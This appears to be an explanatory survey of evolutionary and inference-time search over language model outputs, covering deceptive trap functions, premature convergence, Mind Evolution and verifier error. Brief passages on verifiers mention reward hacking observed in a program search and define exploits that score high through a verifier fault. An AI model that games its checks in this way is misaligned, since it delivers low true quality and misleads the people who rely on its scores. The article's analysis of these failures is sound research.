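# Deceptive fitness landscapes and evolutionary search over language model outputs

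## Evolutionary search, verifiers and inference-time search

Evolutionary search is a family of methods for problems where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A program keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the process. The methods date from the 1960s, and engineers use them for tasks such as scheduling, robot motion and circuit design.

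The idea has a new use with language models. A model can write hundreds of answers to one question, and a second program or model can score them, so the user gets the best-scoring answer instead of the first. Researchers call this inference-time search, or test-time scaling. It uses extra computation to answer the question and does not change the model's weights.

Both uses depend on the score. A search can end with a poor answer because the score is right but hard to optimize, or because the score is wrong, in which case searching harder tends to make the answer worse. Researchers in evolutionary computation have spent decades developing remedies for both problems, but a remedy for one can be useless against the other or even make it worse.

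### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a *population* of candidates, usually random ones. For a delivery firm, each candidate might be a route, written as an ordered list of addresses. A *fitness function* assigns each route a score, perhaps deliveries per hour. *Selection* picks parents, favouring those with higher scores, and *selection pressure* is the strength of that preference. *Mutation* makes a small change to a parent, such as swapping two addresses, while *recombination* combines pieces of several parents into a child. *Replacement* then determines which candidates go on to the next round, or generation. Many algorithms always carry the best candidate over unchanged (elitism), so the best score in the population can never fall. The loop stops when a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

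The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the usual picture of this process, the *fitness landscape*, in 1932. It consists of the candidates, the fitness of each candidate, and the moves between them. Height stands for fitness, and two candidates are neighbours if a single move turns one into the other. A candidate with no higher neighbour is a peak, and a search that only goes uphill stops there even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere.

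The definition of a fitness landscape includes the moves available to the search, so changing the mutation operator can remove some peaks without changing any scores. This matters for language models because they are unusual mutation operators. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the small syntactic edits of older program-evolving systems with the large, meaningful edits a language model can make. A model can rewrite three days of a travel plan at once, where a classical operator would swap two hotels. But a revision that the model almost never writes is effectively absent from the landscape.

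### Inference-time search as the same loop with parts removed

One generation of the loop fits in a line. Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *Squeeze Evolve*, write it, in effect, as

P(t+1) = recombine(select(P(t)))

where P(t) is the population after t generations. They then recover a range of published methods by changing the number of generations, the size of the population and the source of the score. Majority voting is one generation with no recombination at all: the "fitness" of an answer is the number of other attempts that agree with it. Self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, is many generations with a population of one. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, runs many generations against an external evaluator.

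Best-of-N is the simplest form of inference-time search that uses a verifier, meaning any program or model that scores or accepts candidates. The model writes N independent answers. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a learned model scores the finished answers and the one with the highest score is selected. In evolutionary terms, this is a single generation, because the verifier's results for one answer are not used to improve another.

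Beam search selects among partial answers as they are being generated. A process reward model, which scores unfinished answers step by step, rates several partial solutions. The search keeps the top few, continues each in several ways, and scores again. According to *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, this kind of search brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model close to the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter one on three sets of mathematics problems.

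Particle filtering chooses partial answers at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always keeping the top scorers. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) score each partial answer, convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function (each probability is proportional to e raised to the score), and draw the next set of partial answers with replacement. If three partial answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their chances on each draw are about 47%, 32% and 21%. A beam search that keeps only the top one would always drop the other two, which is right only if the scores are exact. Puri and colleagues argue that random selection therefore suits imperfect reward models better, and they report that accuracy on mathematics problems grew with the compute budget 4 to 16 times faster than under deterministic search.

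The argument works well for occasional errors but is weaker for consistent ones. If a reward model overrates one style of reasoning by 0.4 at every step, that style's share relative to other styles grows by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, at each resampling, and by a factor of about 55 over ten steps. Random resampling also doesn't guarantee variety. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes how an overconfident reward model can make resampling nearly greedy, so that good partial answers are lost early.

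Evolutionary search goes back and changes steps that are already written, which beam search and particle filtering don't do. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) make a related point about image and video models in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*. They note that best-of-N selects once at the end and particle methods select along the way, but both only filter what the model proposes, while mutation builds new candidates out of good ones. For text, evolutionary search usually means that the model finishes an answer, receives a score and perhaps comments, and then revises the whole answer.

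*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) shows that best-of-N needs only small changes to become evolutionary search. The method keeps only the best program so far. Each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. The method uses no archive or recombination. Beck, Ogren and Kobren reasonably call it a simple evolutionary algorithm.

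### Mind Evolution

A fuller example is Mind Evolution, which Lee, Fischer and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025). Its best-known test is TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests that set budgets, cuisines and room types. Plans must also follow rules that the request doesn't state, such as ending the trip where it began and not repeating a restaurant.

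The search runs on four separate sub-populations, or islands, an old precaution against loss of variety. On each island, the model (Gemini 1.5 Flash, since superseded) writes five plans independently and revises each one three times, for a total of 20 plans. An ordinary program then parses every plan, subtracts points for each broken constraint, and outputs a written description of what is wrong. A perfect plan scores zero.

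Boltzmann selection chooses the parents of the next generation. It samples from a softmax over scores, as in particle filtering, but the candidates are finished plans. At a temperature of one, plans with scores of 0, −1 and −2 would have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. A new plan can have up to five parents, and one time in six it has none and is written from scratch. To recombine plans, the model reads a prompt containing the parent plans and the problems the evaluator found in them. It first plays a critic who analyses them, then an author who writes a single better plan. Three more rounds of revision follow.

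After each generation, copies of an island's five best plans move to the next island. Every third generation, strong plans from elsewhere replace the populations of the two islands with the lowest average scores. Each island runs five lines of revision per generation, with four plans in each, so four islands produce at most 800 candidates over ten generations. The search stops early if a plan satisfies every constraint.

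Mind Evolution solved 95.6% of the 180 TravelPlanner validation problems. Best-of-N, with the same model, evaluator and limit of 800 candidates, solved 55.6%, and a single attempt solved 5.6%. Mind Evolution also needed fewer model calls, an average of 174 per problem compared with 472 for Best-of-N, because it usually found a valid plan sooner.

Most of Mind Evolution's lead came from having the model read and discuss what was wrong with earlier plans, while selection by score alone contributed rather little. Best-of-N doesn't use the evaluator's written feedback, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this explains its weak results, since a model can learn the unstated rules only from feedback. Their experiments with parts removed also support this explanation. Without the critic, the task-specific hints, the written feedback and the model's help in refilling islands, Mind Evolution solved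 46.1% of the problems, fewer than best-of-N. Adding the critic raised this to 71.1%, adding the hints raised it to 76.1%, and adding the written feedback raised it to 91.1%.

The other qualification, which matters more for what follows, is that these 2025 results used an exact, programmatic evaluator, so a plan that scored zero satisfied the constraints. On the test set, a language model first had to extract the constraints from the request, but it made no errors on the validation set, where Lee and colleagues could check this step. They note that learned evaluators can be noisy and unreliable, and left them to future work.

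### Verifiers, proxy scores and true quality

Most questions that people put to language models have no such evaluator. The *proxy score* is the number that the search selects on, while *true quality* is what the designer wants, which may be difficult or impossible to measure. The two nearly coincide in Mind Evolution. When the proxy is a reward model, a learned verifier that developers usually train on human preferences or correctness labels, the proxy score and true quality differ in ways that depend on how the verifier works.

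*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts verifiers by how they are built. Heuristic verifiers apply fixed rules, so they may reject a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "120 minutes" instead of "2 hours". Discriminative verifiers are trained classifiers that output a number. Generative verifiers are language models that write a critique and a verdict, some after long reasoning. Symbolic verifiers translate an answer into logic or code and check it with a formal tool, which gives the strongest guarantees where this is possible.

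Verifiers also differ in whether they score the finished answer, as outcome reward models do, or the individual steps, as process reward models do. Human labels for steps are expensive, so many developers label a step as correct if a model continuing from it reaches the right final answer within a fixed number of tries. This shortcut is sensible but biased, because it measures whether a model can still succeed from that point. A wrong step that is easy to recover from will therefore be labeled correct.

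For a search, the kind of error matters more than the kind of verifier. A rough way to write it is

proxy score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias is fixed for a given answer and the noise changes each time the verifier runs. Averaging sixteen scorings of the same answer cuts the noise to a quarter and leaves the bias exactly where it was. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, together with finer scores and separate criteria, improves a model's verdicts and with them the results of best-of-N. Repetition can only help with the noise, though. A reward model that returns the same number every time has no noise in this sense, and all of its error counts as bias, however haphazard it looks from one answer to the next.

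A consistent verifier is not necessarily a correct one, though people often confuse the two. Zhao and colleagues evolved answers with a language model as the only judge and checked how stable its verdicts on charts were. Even with the model's randomness turned up, single ratings agreed well, at 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence of low noise but not of correctness, because a judge that always overrated long answers would pass the same test.

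Their results on DevAI, a set of 55 software projects, hint at the gap. Three rounds of evolution raised the share of requirements met, the measure used for selection, from 48.5% to 61.9%, while the number of projects solved completely fell from two (3.64%) to one (1.82%). That difference is far too small to show harm, and a search with four candidates per generation puts little optimization pressure on its judge.

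A verifier that runs code can still be inexact. Beck and colleagues worked on mathematical problems with executable checks, but had to add tests of values and types after observing reward hacking. Reward hacking produces *exploits*, candidates that score high through a fault in the verifier but have little true quality.

### Hard landscapes and wrong scores

A search can return a disappointing answer for several different reasons. The invented numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrate how these failures differ.

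| What went wrong | Returned answer: proxy / true | Best answer: proxy / true | Why the search missed the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 80 / 80 | 100 / 100 | From a draft at 60, the way to the best answer runs down through 50 and 40. Other edits lead up to 80 and stop there. |
| Premature convergence | 80 / 80 | 100 / 100 | A draft at 60 led up through 85 to 100, but copies of a parent at 70 had already crowded it out. |
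| Exploitation | 100 / 30 | 90 / 90 | The verifier has a fault, and the returned answer benefits from it. |
| Random noise | 88 / 70 | 80 / 80 | The returned answer was lucky. A second scoring gives it 71. |

In both deception and premature convergence, the answer with the highest proxy score is also the best answer. In deception, which researchers study with artificial "trap" functions, rising scores lead the search away from that answer. In premature convergence, a path of rising scores did lead there, but the population lost the candidate where the path began. In both cases, a broader or longer search can only help, as long as it keeps the best answer it has found.

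Exploitation reverses this advice. In the table, a search that stopped at the answer scoring 90 would have returned a true quality of 90, while a more thorough search finds the answer scoring 100, whose true quality is 30. This fall in true quality as a search pushes up the proxy score is called over-optimisation. Extra variety does not in itself protect against it, because a more varied population is also more likely to find the fault. Noise is an intermediate case, where the score is right on average and scoring the leading candidates again removes much of the damage.

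If a better answer is available from another source, such as a human expert, scoring it with the same proxy shows whether the search or the proxy was at fault. If it scores higher than the returned answer, the search failed to find it. If it scores lower, and still does when the verifier is run again, the proxy is ranking the answers wrongly. This test is hard to use because it requires a better answer, which is usually what the search was meant to find.

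Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, came close to making this separation experimentally. They evolved control programs that push a T-shaped block onto a target, and measured the fraction of the target the block covered. Coverage averaged 0.62 over five runs when an approximate judge guided the search, and 0.77 when the judge reconstructed the scoring rule exactly. So the imperfect score lowered coverage by about 0.15, although the judges also differed in the comments they gave. The remaining gap to full coverage reflects the difficulty of finding better programs, or perhaps a limit of the task, since it persisted even with exact scoring.

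The same work shows that a bad score harms evolutionary search mainly by changing which programs are generated. In a second set of experiments, on an online shopping task, programs evolved under a cruder judge reached a true reward of 0.697, against 0.780 under a better one. Teng and colleagues then measured the result of picking the truly best program from everything the cruder judge's search had generated. This raised the reward to 0.705, closing only about a tenth of the gap. Best-of-N uses the score only to choose from a finished set of answers, which a better verifier can always rescore. Evolution also uses the score to guide which answers are generated, so rescoring afterwards can't recover better programs that the search never produced.

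## Deceptive functions and misleading landscapes

On a deceptive landscape, partial solutions that score well lead away from the global optimum, the best candidate, even though every score is correct. Researchers studied this problem in the 1980s and 1990s with strings of zeros and ones, because they could calculate exactly where the scores would lead a search. Much less is known about landscapes where the candidates are programs or travel plans and a language model edits them.

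### Schemata and a three-bit example

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that traditionally represents each candidate as a string of bits. It relies on crossover, a form of recombination that swaps segments between two parents. John Holland, who introduced the method in 1975, explained its behaviour in terms of *schemata*, which are patterns that fix some positions of the string and leave the others open. For example, the schema `1*0` covers the strings 100 and 110.

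Every three-bit string belongs to eight schemata, so its score provides a little evidence about all eight. If strings that start with 0 score better on average than strings that start with 1, they will have more offspring, and the pattern `0**` will spread without the algorithm computing an average. According to Holland's schema theorem, short patterns with few fixed positions and above-average scores receive an exponentially growing number of samples. The *building-block hypothesis* is the further claim that crossover then joins good short patterns into good longer ones.

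Deception occurs when the good short patterns are the wrong ones. As Forrest and Mitchell recount in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (1993), Bethke constructed functions of this kind in a 1980 dissertation, and David Goldberg later called them deceptive. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, gives a three-bit example that Goldberg devised:

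| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best string is 111. But the four strings that start with 0 average (28 + 26 + 22 + 0) / 4 = 19, while the four that start with 1 average (14 + 0 + 0 + 30) / 4 = 11. The same calculation for every other pattern with one or two fixed positions gives these averages:

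| Fixed positions | Average fitness of each schema |
|---|---|
| First | `0**` 19, `1**` 11 |
| Second | `*0*` 17, `*1*` 13 |
| Third | `**0` 16, `**1` 14 |
| First and second | `00*` 27, `01*` 11, `10*` 7, `11*` 15 |
| First and third | `0*0` 25, `0*1` 13, `1*0` 7, `1*1` 15 |
| Second and third | `*00` 21, `*01` 13, `*10` 11, `*11` 15 |

Zeros have the higher average in every row. A population that follows these averages fills up with 000, which scores 28. Changing one bit of 000 lowers the score to 26, 22 or 14, and changing two bits lowers it to 0. Only changing all three bits at once raises it.

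There are only eight strings, so any search would soon try 111 by luck. A problem becomes hard when it contains many such blocks and the search has to get all of them right.

### Trap functions and linkage

Ackley's *trap functions* produce the same effect in strings of any length. The score depends only on u, the number of ones in a string of L bits:

f(u) = a(z − u)/z if u ≤ z

f(u) = b(u − z)/(L − z) if u > z

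Here b is the score of the best string, all ones, and a is the lower score of the false peak, all zeros. The two slopes meet at z ones, where the score is zero. Yang's example has L = 4, a = 0.6, b = 1 and z = 3, so strings with zero to four ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 1. If a search starts from the all-zero string and adds ones one at a time, the score falls three times before it rises to the maximum.

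Functions can be more or less deceptive. In this trap, strings that start with 0 average 0.30 and strings that start with 1 average 0.25, so single-bit patterns point away from the optimum. Among patterns with three fixed bits, however, `000*` and `111*` tie at 0.50. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) gives the usual definition, which counts a tie as deceptive because the pattern containing the false peak is no worse than its competitors. If a falls from 0.6 to 0.5, three-bit patterns favour ones, although one-bit and two-bit patterns still favour zeros.

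Researchers build a hard test by joining several traps end to end and adding their scores. Ten copies of Goldberg's three-bit function make a 30-bit string whose best score is 300, while all zeros score 280. Suppose a search has reached all zeros, never accepts a lower score, and flips each bit with probability 1/30. The chance of flipping exactly the three bits of a given block is about 1 in 67,000. Correcting all ten blocks this way takes roughly 200,000 attempts.

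A search given the block boundaries would need only 80 evaluations. It could try all eight settings of the first block while holding everything else fixed, keep the best, and go on to the next block. This works because the blocks' scores add up, so the best setting of one doesn't depend on the others. The false slope inside each block doesn't matter, because the search can move from 000 to 111 without passing through 001 or 011.

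*Linkage learning* is the attempt to discover the blocks during the search from patterns in the population. In Goldberg's function, strings with exactly two ones in a block get no points for that block and tend to die out, while strings with 000 or 111 there do well. Among the survivors, a one in a block's second position therefore makes a one in its third more likely, whereas positions in different blocks are not connected in this way. An algorithm can model these dependencies and then copy or change the connected positions together.

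Yang tested a cruder method related to this idea on the ten-block problem. The algorithm groups the positions where at least 85% of candidates agree and occasionally inverts all the bits in that group in one string. Group inversion raised the number of successful runs out of 100 from 31 to 86 at a mutation rate of about 0.003 per bit, and from 5 to 81 at a rate of 0.001. It made little difference at the higher rate of 1/30.

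Whitley proved that in a fully deceptive function, where all the shorter patterns lead the search away from the best string, the false peak is the exact opposite of that string. Inverting the values the population shares is then a very good guess, which gives the method an advantage that real problems rarely offer. A mediocre travel plan, for example, has no opposite, and the best plan need not differ from it in every detail.

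### Crossing a valley

A search that can't identify blocks can still escape a false peak by making a lucky jump or by accepting worse candidates for a while. In *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017) compare these two strategies mathematically.

The jump suits an elitist search, which never gives up its best candidate. Standard mutation flips each of n bits with probability 1/n, so the chance of changing exactly k particular bits and no others is

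(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k)

For a string of 100 bits, the chance of making the jump is about 1 in 270 for one bit, 1 in 27,000 for two, 1 in 2.7 million for three and 1 in 26 billion for five. Each extra bit makes the jump about a hundred times rarer. The depth of the valley doesn't matter because the search never visits the bottom.

An algorithm that accepts worse candidates can walk across a wide valley in small steps if the valley is shallow, whereas one that jumps across needs a narrow valley but can cross it at any depth. Oliveto and colleagues analyse the Metropolis algorithm, which changes one bit at a time, always accepts improvements, and accepts a loss of d points with probability e^(−αd), so a larger α makes it accept losses less often. The time it needs to cross a valley grows roughly with e^(αD), where D is the valley's total depth. With α = 1, a valley 3 points deep multiplies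 the time by about 20, and one 15 points deep by about 3 million.

Both of those searches keep a single candidate. A population can leave a false peak gradually while still favouring high scores. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2021), in *Non-elitist evolutionary algorithms excel in fitness landscapes with sparse deceptive regions*, identify a class of landscapes where this works. The false peaks must be sparse, meaning that most mutations of a candidate on a peak move it off the peak. The valley beyond must be dense, meaning that a fixed share of single-bit changes keep a candidate in the valley or move it further along the path to the optimum. In one of their results, at most 1% of the candidates at any given distance from a deceptive candidate are also deceptive, and the fixed share for the valley is at least four-ninths.

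On the worst landscapes in this class, every elitist algorithm of a very general type needs time exponential in the string's length. Once all its candidates are on the false peak, it rejects any candidate in the valley because that candidate scores lower. Several standard ways of keeping an elitist population varied don't help, since they only decide between candidates with equal scores. But some non-elitist algorithms, which replace the whole population each generation, need only polynomial time.

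Tournament selection, which draws three candidates at random and makes the best one a parent, shows why. Suppose half the population sits on the false peak. A parent comes from the peak unless all three draws miss it, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If mutation flips about 1.1 bits per child on average, only a third of children are exact copies, and nearly all the others fall off the peak. The peak's share of the population therefore drops from 50% to about 29% in one generation and keeps falling. Mutation does less harm in the valley. If a quarter of single-bit changes are safe there, at least 42% of children stay in the valley or move beyond it, which is enough for their number to grow once few candidates on the peak outrank them.

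Discarding old candidates isn't enough on its own. Under *comma selection*, the algorithm discards all parents and picks the next ones evenly from the best μ children. Once μ children are on the false peak, all the new parents come from there, and Dang and colleagues prove that this method can take exponential time. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) had already analysed comma selection and expressed scepticism about non-elitism. The later result from Dang and colleagues narrows that scepticism, because it shows that the benefit of non-elitism depends on how selection treats lower-ranked candidates and on a mutation rate close to the highest one at which the search still makes progress.

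Elitism is common in searches with language models. Hill sampling keeps only its best program so far, so it can leave a false peak only if a single edit produces a program at least as good. Deception doesn't affect best-of-N, because it never uses one answer's score to decide where to look next. A more radical response to deception is novelty search, which rewards candidates for being different and ignores the score.

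### The dispute over deception

By the early 1990s, many researchers used "deceptive" and "hard for a genetic algorithm" almost interchangeably. Das and Whitley made this claim in the title of a 1991 paper, *The only challenging problems are deceptive*. The strongest evidence against it came from a set of functions that genetic algorithms failed to optimize for reasons other than deception.

Reiko Tanese designed these functions for a 1989 dissertation. Each one scores a 32-bit string by adding up 32 terms. Each term is a fixed amount, added or subtracted depending on whether the number of ones in, say, eight positions is even or odd. For the best string, every term is positive. Tanese expected the functions to vary in difficulty, but the genetic algorithm did badly on all of them, and simple hill climbing with random restarts did better.

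Forrest and Mitchell repeated the experiment with 20 functions. Neither the genetic algorithm nor hill climbing ever found the optimum. The genetic algorithm's best string averaged 88.1% of the maximum score, and hill climbing's averaged 95.4%.

Forrest and Mitchell traced the failure mainly to overlap between the terms. In a 32-bit string, each position belongs to about eight terms, so a change that satisfies one term usually upsets others. When they spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, each position belonged to only about two. The genetic algorithm then found the optimum in 19 of 20 runs, and hill climbing found it in all 20, even though the number of possible strings had grown from about 4 billion to more than 10^38.

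A second cause was a lack of useful short patterns. Fixing fewer than eight bits leaves every term as likely to be positive as negative, so all those patterns have the same average score and neither guide nor mislead the search. Switching off crossover made no significant difference, as expected if there were no building blocks to combine.

Forrest and Mitchell proved that whenever schemata compete for the same positions in Tanese's functions, at least one of the winners contains the global optimum, which rules out full deception. The functions might still be deceptive in a milder way, because several schemata can tie for first place and the standard definitions assume a single winner. This matters little for Forrest and Mitchell's main argument, which rests on the experiment showing that reducing the overlap made the problem easy.

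The *Royal Road* functions are a cleaner case because their designers deliberately left out deception. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) rewarded a 64-bit string for each complete block of eight ones, with extra rewards when neighbouring blocks were complete. Every reward points towards the optimum. Yet the genetic algorithm took 590 generations on average, compared with 427 without the extra rewards for neighbouring blocks. These rewards slowed the search because the first strings to earn a large reward took over the population, and good blocks found only in other strings were lost.

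John Grefenstette attacked the theory behind deception more directly in *Deception Considered Harmful* (1993). The averages in the three-bit example cover all possible strings equally, but a genetic algorithm samples only its current population, which stops being a fair sample after the first few rounds of selection, so the averages it responds to can be very different. In an example of the kind Grefenstette used, each ten-bit string is read as a number between 0 and 1 and scores the square of that number, except that the string of all zeros scores 2,048. Every schema that contains this string averages at least 2, and no other schema averages more than 1, so by the usual definition the function contains no deception. But until a search finds that string, every score it measures is a square, and these scores lead it towards ones.

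A function can also be deceptive and cause little trouble. Forrest and Mitchell note that the deception may be slight, or that the false peak may be almost as high as the true one. In the ten-block problem, a search that ends at the false peak in every block still scores 280 out of 300. That might satisfy an engineer, but not someone who needs a correct proof.

Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed a different measure in 1995, *fitness-distance correlation*. It is the correlation r, across a sample of candidates, between fitness and distance from the nearest global optimum. If fitness rises as distance falls, r is negative and the search should be easy. They suggested treating a landscape as misleading if r is above 0.15. For Goldberg's three-bit function, with distance counted in bit flips, r is 0.32, so the measure correctly classifies the function as misleading.

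The measure gives the same value for ten or a hundred joined copies, because the covariance and both variances grow in proportion. It detects that the score points the wrong way, but not how much harder the extra copies make the problem.

The correlation r can also wrongly mark an easy function as misleading. One such function awards 20-bit strings one point for every zero, so the score leads away from the string of all ones. The exception is a narrow ridge that starts at all zeros and fills in ones from the left, with a higher score at each step until it reaches all ones, the optimum. A hill climber that flips single bits easily finds the optimum by climbing until it meets the ridge and then following it to the end. But the ridge contains only 21 of about a million strings, so r stays close to +1, the value that indicates the most misleading landscape. Calculating r also requires knowing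 the optimum beforehand, which limits its practical use.

The critics were right about the general claim. Deception is one way a search can fail even when the score is correct, and neither schema averages nor fitness-distance correlation can reliably predict how hard a problem will be for a particular algorithm.

### Landscapes made of language model edits

None of these calculations carries over directly to programs or prose, which have no fixed positions and no natural way to count the steps between two candidates. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the steps using the search itself. They build a graph of every program that an evolutionary search produces, attach a score to each program, and link two programs if the language model generated one from the other.

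Liu and colleagues applied this method to six tasks. Four were to write rules of thumb for packing or routing problems, one was to control a car in a simulated valley, and one was to find a formula for bacterial growth. Each run evaluated up to 2,000 programs with a population of 20. They also compared six models, including GPT-4o-Mini and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

The landscapes looked rugged and had many separate peaks of similar height, especially in the packing and routing tasks. Liu and colleagues found no "funnel", a broad slope that leads the search towards one good region. In most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range, but in the bacterial growth task, 98% were far from the best formula, probably because a small change to a formula can completely alter its predictions.

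This is useful evidence about where searches go, but weaker evidence about the landscape itself. A program looks like a peak in the graph if the search never produced a better child from it, even though the model might have written one on the next attempt. Liu and colleagues also report that the graphs are sparse, with 2.2 to 4.8 links per program on the travelling salesman task. Some of that sparsity is unavoidable, because a family tree in which every program has one parent averages just under two links per program, whatever the landscape looks like.

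A rugged landscape is not necessarily deceptive. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) describes a rugged landscape as one with several local peaks, where neighbouring candidates have only weakly related scores. Such a landscape can still slope towards the optimum overall. A trap function has one long, smooth slope, but it is deceptive because following that slope consistently leads the search away from the optimum.

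A direct test for deception would take many early drafts with different scores, run the same search many times from each, and count how often it reaches the best known solution. If searches from higher-scoring drafts succeeded less often, the landscape would be deceptive for that search. Liu and colleagues didn't run a test like this, so their results don't show whether the landscape is deceptive. The test also needs trustworthy scores for the drafts, since a process reward model that misjudges unfinished answers would produce the same pattern.

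Deception depends on the moves available to the search. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* calls its test problem deceptive only with respect to particular mutation and crossover operators. Louis and Rawlins, in *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, show this dependence with a function that has two false peaks, one with ones only in the left half of the string and the other with ones only in the right half. Mutation must change half the string at once to get from either peak to the optimum, which is all ones, but crossover can get there in a single step by joining the good half of each.

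Crossover can combine the two peaks only if the population contains candidates from both at the same time. On 30-bit strings, mutation alone found the optimum in 18% of runs and ordinary crossover in 27%. Crossover found it in every run when the selection method treated the two halves as separate goals and so preserved both kinds of candidate. These percentages come from only 11 runs per method, but crossover with this selection method also did best on 40-bit strings, where it found the optimum in 73% of runs and the other two methods never did.

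A language model can also cross a fitness valley with one large edit. Suppose a travel plan visits two cities in an expensive order. Reversing them means changing the trains, the hotel dates and the restaurants, and any one of these changes alone breaks the plan. For an operator that swaps one item at a time, this is a wide valley. A model can rewrite the whole plan in one step, so no broken intermediate version has to survive selection. The purpose of linkage learning is also to change connected parts together, and a language model can often identify those parts from the meaning of the text.

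The waiting time for bitwise mutation depends on how many bits have to change, while for a model it depends on the probability that the model writes the better version. If that probability is 1 in 50, the search needs about 50 attempts on average, whether the rewrite changes three words or three hundred. A one-line change that the model almost never writes can therefore take longer to find than a complete rewrite.

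Some evidence suggests that models' rewrites vary less than one might expect. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to modify small programs that controlled an agent on a grid. The models made 300 modifications in a row, and every valid result was accepted, so selection played no part. To separate real changes in design from minor substitutions, the researchers compared the programs' structures, ignoring details such as whether an instruction read "left" or "right".

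In 150 such chains, using 50 differently worded prompts, the typical chain visited about 10 structures. A classical operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143 from the same starting points. Many chains eventually switched back and forth between two programs. A model that keeps returning to the same few designs can cross a valley only if one of those designs is on the other side.

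The experiment used a very small programming language, and selection might push a model out of these loops. The results also varied between models. Over 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225 structures. Each combination of model and prompt had only one run, but the differences are large.

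Gurkan and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt more thoroughly, with 30 runs for each of four wordings on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A chain visited 1.7 structures on average when they asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when they asked for "exploratory modifications", which is about as many as with the classical operator. Some prompts with nearly the same meaning gave very different results, so it is hard to predict which designs a search can reach without testing the actual prompt this way.

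## Premature convergence in populations and in language model search

In premature convergence, the population loses the candidate from which a path of rising scores led to the best candidate. Selection causes most of this loss, and chance causes some. Mutation can repair the loss in either case, but only if it keeps producing new designs, which language models often fail to do.

### Takeover by selection

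In their classic analysis, *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb study selection alone, without mutation or recombination. They start with a population that contains one copy of the best candidate, apply selection repeatedly, and calculate how fast the copies spread. Rudolph defines the *takeover time* as the expected number of rounds until the whole population consists of copies of that candidate.

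The calculation is simplest for binary tournaments, which draw two candidates at random, copy the better one, and repeat until the next generation is full. Suppose the best candidate makes up a share p of the population. A place goes to some other candidate only if both draws miss the best one, which has probability (1 − p)². The best candidate's share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)², and after t generations it is

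1 − (1 − p)^(2^t)

For one copy among 100 candidates, p is 0.01:

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best candidate | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

Larger tournaments work faster. If each tournament has s candidates, s replaces 2 in the formula, and the best candidate fills all but one of n places after about

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

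generations. For 100 candidates this gives about 8.8 generations with pairs and 4.4 with groups of four. Enlarging the population helps surprisingly little, since 10,000 candidates with binary tournaments hold out for only about 16.5 generations.

Tournament selection depends only on how candidates rank, so a candidate that scores 0.1% higher than the rest takes over as quickly as one that scores twice as high. Under proportional selection, where a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, a candidate that scores 1% higher than all the others would need about 450 generations to grow from 1% to 47% of the population. Both methods use only the score, so an exploit spreads as fast as a real improvement with the same score.

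Many searches with language models keep a pool of the best candidates found so far, and each candidate added replaces the worst. Goldberg and Deb analyse an early algorithm of this type, Genitor, and find that its selection is very strong. Because it removes only the worst candidates, the number of copies of the best one grows by a factor of about 2.7 per generation even when it chooses parents at random, compared with 2 for binary tournaments. With a strong preference for high-ranking parents, the factor rises to 7.4. Goldberg and Deb suspect that the resulting premature convergence is why Genitor's designer turned to large or multiple populations.

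Takeover does harm only when it happens before the search has found the right region. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) proves that a wrong takeover can greatly slow the search. The test function has two slopes, one for strings with mostly ones and one for strings with mostly zeros, and one slope has a lower peak than the other. Random strings start near the middle, so the early leader's slope is a matter of chance. If the leader is far enough ahead, its relatives almost certainly fill the population before anything on the other slope catches up. If they are on the slope with the lower peak, the time to reach the optimum becomes exponential in nearly the square root of the string's length. Moving gradually to the other slope would require passing through less fit strings in the middle, which are discarded by an algorithm that always removes its worst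 candidate.

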